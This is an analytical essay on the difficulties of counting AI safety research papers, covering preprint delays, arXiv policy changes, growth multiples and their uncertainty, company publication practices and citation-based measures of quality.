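Information about the delay between preprint and conference is scarce for AI conferences, but *TopVenues* (2026) measured it for computer security conferences, where some jailbreak research appears. It found preprints for 742 of 2,537 papers (29.2%) from four leading security conferences in 2024 and 2025. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only arXiv's security category. Half of the preprints appeared at least 154 days before the conference, and a tenth more than 442 days before.

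*TopVenues* counted days from the start of the month of each conference. Many indexes give only a year, and software often turns a bare year into 1 January. A paper posted to arXiv in March and presented in August would then seem to have been posted after the conference.

The month of the conference determines how much the choice of date matters. If delays in machine learning are similar, a typical ICLR paper, presented in April or May, had a preprint in the previous year, while a typical ICML paper from July or NeurIPS paper from December had one in the same year. Switching from conference to preprint dates would therefore move many ICLR papers back a year but leave most ICML and NeurIPS papers in the same year.

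Some authors post to arXiv only after acceptance. Sutton and Gong, cited by Lin and colleagues, found that 23% of papers from leading computer science conferences in 2017 were on arXiv, and that 56% of those had appeared there before or during review. For the other 44%, the preprint date is a poor indicator of when the work was ready.

The research itself is older still. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured how old language models were when studies evaluating them were published. The median age was 218 days for preprints and 509 days for conference papers. At that rate, conference papers from the second half of 2025 would typically have tested models released in the first half of 2024.

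Review accounts for only part of that difference. Models in journal articles were already a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript. The figures come from different studies, not successive versions of the same ones, so researchers who send work to journals may choose older models or take longer to write.

### Incomplete recent years

Because ETO's data for the latest two years may be incomplete, its figures can understate growth. Suppose the number of papers doubles from 100 to 200, but the corpus contains 95% of the first year's papers and 75% of the second's. The counts would be 95 and 150, a rise of 58% instead of 100%.

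ETO's rule of using the earliest date can also change a paper's year. If a 2025 conference paper enters the corpus before its 2024 preprint, ETO first dates the paper 2025, then changes the date to 2024 after merging the two records.

Researchers can estimate the share of papers missing from the newest year if they save ETO's yearly counts from each release. If the count for 2022 rose by 20% in the two years after ETO first published it, the newest year's count may need a similar increase. This correction works only if ETO's sources stay the same, and they have changed in the past.

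Gaps in conference counts are easier to see, because a conference's list of accepted papers is missing until it publishes its proceedings and nearly complete afterwards. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published their proceedings. The three-conference count included 2026 without NeurIPS, so its number of papers for that year is too low.

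### Changes in arXiv's rules

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. A review article surveys existing research, and a position paper argues for a point of view.

The news outlet 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and that arXiv blamed language models for making it quick to write papers without new results. It also described the change as stricter enforcement of old rules more than a new policy. The effect on paper counts is the same either way.

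Fewer safety surveys and position papers will appear on arXiv, and those that do will appear later. The rule took effect late in 2025, so 2026 is the first full year it affects. If a fifth of safety papers on arXiv had been surveys or position papers, and the rule kept out three-quarters of them, the count would fall by 15% with no change in research. Nobody seems to have measured the real effect on safety papers. It could be larger than in most of computer science, because safety research has traditionally included research agendas and arguments about risk. If *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* were submitted for the first time today, moderators might well ask for proof of peer review.

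Some review and position papers will go to repositories other than arXiv. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, invites Stanford authors to deposit such papers there and get a DOI immediately. An index that covers these repositories could still find the papers, but an arXiv search would not.

The simplest way to keep an arXiv series comparable is to remove review and position papers from every year, including those before the rule change. This lowers all the totals but prevents readers from mistaking the rule's effect for a slowdown in research. A researcher who wants to include these papers could instead report them as a separate series and mark the date of the rule change on the chart.

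In May 2026, 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission clearly showed that they hadn't checked text from a language model, for example by citing papers that don't exist. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each author to two new submissions a calendar month. That still allows 24 papers a year, so the limit probably affects few safety researchers directly.

The growth that led to the limit matters more for safety's share of papers. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions across all subjects in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and attributes part of the rise to AI tools. The limit had not reversed the trend by October, when arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author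 cap* (2026). The number of safety papers on arXiv would have had to nearly double between September 2024 and September 2026 to keep the same share of all submissions.

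## From a raw count to a claim about growth

One set of yearly counts can support very different claims about growth. The three-conference count, in which a language model classified every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, gives these figures:

| | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 9 | 744 | 83 times |
| All accepted papers | 2,701 | 12,249 | 4.5 times |
| Safety's share | 0.33% | 6.07% | 18 times |
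| Papers on other subjects | 2,692 | 11,505 | 4.3 times |

The number of safety papers grew 83-fold in six years, but the conferences added 12 papers on other subjects for every safety paper they added. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that the field is booming, or the second to argue that it is neglected.

The 83-fold rise combines the growth of the conferences with the growth of safety's share:

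growth in safety papers = growth in all papers × growth in share

4.54 × 18.2 ≈ 83

If safety's share had stayed at its 2019 level, the conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025. If the share had risen as it did but the conferences had stayed the same size, they would have accepted about 164. The share better measures whether researchers are giving safety more of their attention, while the raw count is more useful to someone who has to read, review or fund the work.

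### A starting count of nine

A few misclassified papers can greatly change a growth multiple that starts from only nine. If the language model missed three safety papers from 2019, the true rise was 62-fold, and if it wrongly included three, the rise was 124-fold.

Chance matters even if every label is right, because a few different decisions by reviewers could have changed the 2019 count noticeably. Statisticians often model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a fixed average rate. McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* gives a 95% interval of 4.12 to 17.08 for a count of 9. With an underlying average of 4.12, the chance of nine or more papers would be only 2.5%, and with an average of 17.08, the chance of nine or fewer would also be 2.5%.

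Dividing 744 by those limits gives a rise of anywhere from 44-fold to 181-fold. The same calculation for later starting years gives much narrower ranges:

| Starting year | Safety papers | Growth by 2025 | 95% range | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 83 times | 44 to 181 | 2.1 times |
| 2020 | 26 | 29 times | 20 to 44 | 2.0 times |
| 2022 | 48 | 16 times | 12 to 21 | 2.5 times |
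| 2023 | 101 | 7 times | 6 to 9 | 2.7 times |

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the 2025 count, which is only about 7% either way. They are also calculated as if papers were independent, but one research group may submit several papers on the same idea, so the real ranges are probably wider. A reader who only wants to know how many safety papers the conferences accepted in 2019 needs no range except an allowance for labelling errors.

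Starting in 2020 instead of 2019 cuts the multiple from 83 to 29 but hardly changes the average yearly growth. Even the extremes of the 2019 range, 44-fold and 181-fold, mean average growth of 1.9 and 2.4 times per year. It is therefore much safer to claim that the number of safety papers has roughly doubled every year than that it has grown 83-fold.

Low starting points also affect comparisons between countries. ETO's latest figures show 1,481% growth for India, but if that growth was steady, only about 65 of India's 2,327 papers over the six years were from 2019. India's six-year total is still a fifth of the American one.

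### Why ETO's share stays near 2%

ETO's yearly count of safety papers grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, yet ETO put safety's share of AI research at 2% in both its 2024 and 2025 releases. Part of the reason is that AI research as a whole also grew, by 121% according to ETO. The safety count was thus multiplied by 4.15 and the total by 2.21, so safety's yearly share rose by a factor of about 1.9 (4.15 / 2.21).

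The 2% figure hides this rise because it covers six years together. ETO's totals allow a rough reconstruction of the yearly shares, if both kinds of research grew at a steady rate:

| | Safety papers | All AI papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 2,200 | about 130,000 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | about 9,100 | about 287,000 | 3.2% |
| 2017–2022 together | about 30,000 | about 1.2 million | 2.5% |

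Consecutive releases share most of their data, so at these growth rates, moving the six-year period forward by a year would raise the share only from 2.5% to 2.8%. Rounding to a whole percentage can hide or exaggerate a change that small.

In its 2025 release, ETO explained the low share by saying that AI research was growing too. That is true, but a reader could easily conclude that safety research had grown only as fast as AI research overall. Publishing the share for each year would prevent this misunderstanding, and ETO has the data to do so.

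The same division works for individual countries. According to ETO, the yearly number of AI papers of all kinds grew by 35% for American authors and 119% for Chinese authors between 2019 and 2024. Combined with the growth in safety papers, these figures imply that safety's share of AI research rose by about a quarter for American authors and more than doubled for Chinese authors, where it started much lower.

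### When each series turns upward

Growth at a constant rate looks flat and then steep on an ordinary chart, so the point where a curve seems to take off can depend on the scale of the chart. A real upturn is a rise in the growth rate. The three-conference count has one in 2024, when the number of safety papers grew 3.7-fold after roughly doubling the year before. Other counts turn upward at different times:

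| Count | Main content | Upturn |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Several subfields, with most growth in interpretability | 2015 |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Peer-reviewed work, much of it on noisy data | 2016 |
| Toner and Acharya | Mostly adversarial examples and interpretability | About 2017, for robustness |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Alignment papers and forum posts | After 2017 |
| Azmi and colleagues | Papers that use the phrases "AI safety" or "safe AI" | 2023 |
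| Silva and Oduro | Conference papers under a narrow definition | 2024 |
| Three-conference count | Conference papers under a narrow definition | 2024 |

Counts using broad definitions mostly turn upward in the mid-2010s, while those applying narrow definitions to conferences do so in 2023 or 2024. Kirchner and colleagues' collection centres on alignment but still shows an early upturn, partly because the Alignment Forum opened in 2018.

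ETO's broad series had already been growing for years when it jumped again in 2023. The prominent groups of safety papers ETO found for 2017 to 2022 included work on data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. Much of that research would not count as safety under Silva and Oduro's rules, so the growth in that research could not have appeared in their series.

The choice of series affects any comparison of safety research with advances in AI. Under the narrow definitions, safety research at conferences took off soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, allowing for the delay before publication, which makes it look like a response to chat models. Under the broad definitions, it took off about seven years earlier, soon after researchers discovered adversarial examples and as deep learning spread. Because the two series cover different bodies of research,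 someone could use the first to argue that researchers wait for a dramatic product before they take safety seriously, and the second to argue that they started well in advance.

### Why counts can't identify a cause

Even an upturn that closely follows a new product doesn't show that the product caused it, because language-model research as a whole grew over the same period. Khanbayov and Kurban's figures for five conferences imply that papers with "language model" in their keywords increased at least 11-fold between 2022 and 2025. Safety papers in the three-conference count increased 16-fold. The two sets of conferences differ, but the comparison suggests that safety's share of language-model research rose far less than its share of all papers, which rose sixfold.

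Chat models may have drawn new people into safety research, or people who had already moved to language models may have found safety a convenient subject. Some of the growth may not reflect a change of interest. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count without changing the kind of work they did. Looking at the earlier papers of people who published on safety in 2024 would help to separate these explanations.

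The overall acceptance rates of the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%, so the conferences grew mainly because they received more submissions. But the three-conference count has no separate acceptance rate for safety papers, so it can't show whether safety's share rose because researchers submitted more safety papers or because reviewers became more willing to accept them.

Money from established safety funders probably doesn't directly explain most of the rise, because only about a quarter of the safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. It could still have contributed indirectly, for example if funded researchers published tools or benchmarks that others then used.

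### Work that never becomes a countable paper

Some safety research appears only on websites. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* found papers through citations and acknowledged that this works badly for anything outside arXiv. Its database had nothing from *Distill*, an online journal known for interpretability research, and had missed two papers from a website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes. The reader who pointed out these gaps, a former member of that team, added that the team's monthly updates were valuable and that the web versions of its papers contained many extra results.

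AI companies also publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model. A system card may contain months of work on dangerous capabilities, which may help explain why that subject is so rare in the conference counts.

Other work stays inside companies. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) give several reasons in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Safety research can also make models more capable, so publishing it may help competitors. Research on resisting attacks may help attackers, and some results could have national security implications. Sometimes the researchers don't want to write a paper. Delaney and colleagues think interpretability research can be published with few problems, while robustness research is especially likely to stay private, so published papers may give a distorted picture of what companies study.

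Google DeepMind is the best-documented case of deliberate withholding. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026). According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing that its own models performed worse than others, and work revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Finding weaknesses in models is a large part of safety research, so such a policy could affect safety papers more than most others.

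An embargo affects a yearly count differently from a refusal to publish. Suppose a company produces 100 papers a year and starts delaying all of them by six months in January. It will publish 50 that year and 100 in each later year. If it instead permanently withholds half its papers, the count stays at 50. If it withholds a larger proportion every year, the count could fall while its research grows.

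### Two counts of company papers

Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to know which kinds of safety research companies were already doing, so that other funders could avoid duplicating it. They counted papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. To be included, a paper had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. It also had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author from one of them.

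They read through the companies' websites and searched arXiv for papers with relevant words in the title. They then judged each candidate themselves and put it in one category, using a language model to check the categories. They first counted 61 papers:

| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 21 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model computes its outputs) | 17 |
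| Robustness | 8 |
| Safety evaluations | 7 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Honest AI | 2 |
| Model organisms (models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety, unlearning, control of untrusted AI | 0 |

A corrected version has 80 papers, an increase of 31%. Even a careful hand count of three companies can miss many papers. One reader found that the data left out about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. Delaney replied that neither search had found those papers, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently.

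The companies also use the word "paper" differently. Delaney and colleagues counted one of Anthropic's collections of short research updates because Anthropic's website called it a paper. Anthropic produced 12 of the 17 interpretability papers in the first version, but some of that lead may come from its looser use of the word and from the missing DeepMind work.

To allow for unpublished research, Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They concluded that companies were likely to neglect multi-agent safety, model organisms and safety by design. This is a sensible way to guess what research companies might be doing in private, but it can't measure how much they are doing.

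Strauss, Moure and colleagues used a much broader definition in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Of these, 383 came from the companies, nearly five times Delaney and colleagues' corrected total. But this count covers two more companies and a longer period, requires only one author from a company per paper, and includes research on products already in use.

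Most of their papers came from OpenAlex. Since OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, they also collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They searched titles and abstracts for safety words, which roughly halved the collection, and then had a language model check the matches. The words included "evaluation", "testing" and "control", so the results depended heavily on the model's judgment. The paper gives three different names for OpenAI models when it describes the classification, which makes the work hard to reproduce.

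Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the risks of products in everyday use. Using short keyword lists, they found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with subjects such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance and copyright. The medical list, for example, had terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so a paper about doctors and patients could go uncounted. They also excluded system cards, where companies describe some of their work on persuasion. The count is reasonably good evidence that companies publish few papers on these subjects, but it doesn't show that they do little work on them.

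Strauss and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and suggested that commercial secrecy and a shift towards products might explain it. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have less reason for secrecy. Incomplete records for 2024 probably explain part of the fall at all four institutions.

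Staff who change employers can also affect such figures. Fortune reports an estimate that a quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic. Their papers could disappear from a count that relied on OpenAlex alone, even if they continued the same research.

### The objection that counts ignore quality

*i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* collected close to 4,000 papers. Its author, who was new to the field, thought that most were not substantive, that academics usually write papers to build a reputation and get good jobs, and that the number of papers makes the useful ones harder to find. This is one person's impression, but many people who work on safety would probably agree with some of it.

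Even if most papers are not useful, the number of useful papers grows as fast as the total as long as the useful proportion stays constant. If that proportion changes, the total gives a misleading growth rate. For example, if the total rises from 100 to 1,000 while the useful proportion falls from 30% to 10%, the number of useful papers rises from 30 to 100, which is 3.3-fold growth instead of tenfold.

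One reply is to weight papers by citations. ETO found that the average AI safety paper from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI paper. This suggests that other researchers don't ignore safety papers. It is weaker evidence of quality, because researchers also cite papers that provide a standard benchmark or that they think are wrong.

A small share of papers receives most of the citations, so a single missing record can substantially change a citation-weighted total. ETO's data for 2019 to 2024 include 1,643 papers with American authors among the world's most-cited tenth of safety papers. These make up 14% of American safety papers but have about 68% of the citations. Strauss and colleagues' data omit all of the roughly 13,000 citations to one OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly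 three-quarters.

Citation counts also understate recent growth because new papers have had little time to be cited. Suppose every paper gets 10 citations a year. At the end of 2025, papers from the middle of 2019 would have 65 each and papers from the middle of 2025 would have five. The 83-fold rise in the three-conference count would become a sixfold rise in citations. Counting only the citations each paper receives in its first two years would be fairer, but the series would have to stop two years before the present.

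Counting people instead of papers reduces the influence of prolific authors. The State of AI Report (2022) estimated that 300 safety researchers worked at large AI labs, up from fewer than 100 in the previous year's report. Safety papers in the three-conference count rose only from 31 to 48 between 2021 and 2022, so the number of researchers may have risen sharply before the number of papers did. However, some of the increase in researchers may reflect a better search, because the earlier figure covered only people the report had identified. Counting authors, by contrast, can overstate the number of safety researchers, because someone who helped with one safety paper counts as much as someone who works on safety full time.

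Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper and half its citations. This lowered the companies' safety total from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. The method makes comparisons between institutions fairer, but a poor paper still counts as much as a good one unless citations or another measure of quality is added.

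The three-conference count includes scores for how central safety is to each paper, so researchers could also calculate separate growth rates for all safety papers and for those mainly about safety. If the two rates were similar, the growth could not be due to papers with only a loose connection to safety. But the scores don't measure quality. A paper can be entirely about safety and still be bad, and Riedel considered the robustness papers that he expected to remove from the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* high-quality work.

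Language models can also score quality, but their scores need testing before anyone relies on them. The database of nearly 4,000 papers includes Claude's ratings for novelty and applicability, and its author advises readers not to rely on them much. A better test would be to have several experts rate a random sample of papers from each year without seeing the authors, dates or citation counts. Hiding the dates wouldn't remove every bias, because the experts could probably guess the age of many papers from the models studied in them. But a few hundred ratings would still give the first direct evidence of whether quality changed as the field grew.
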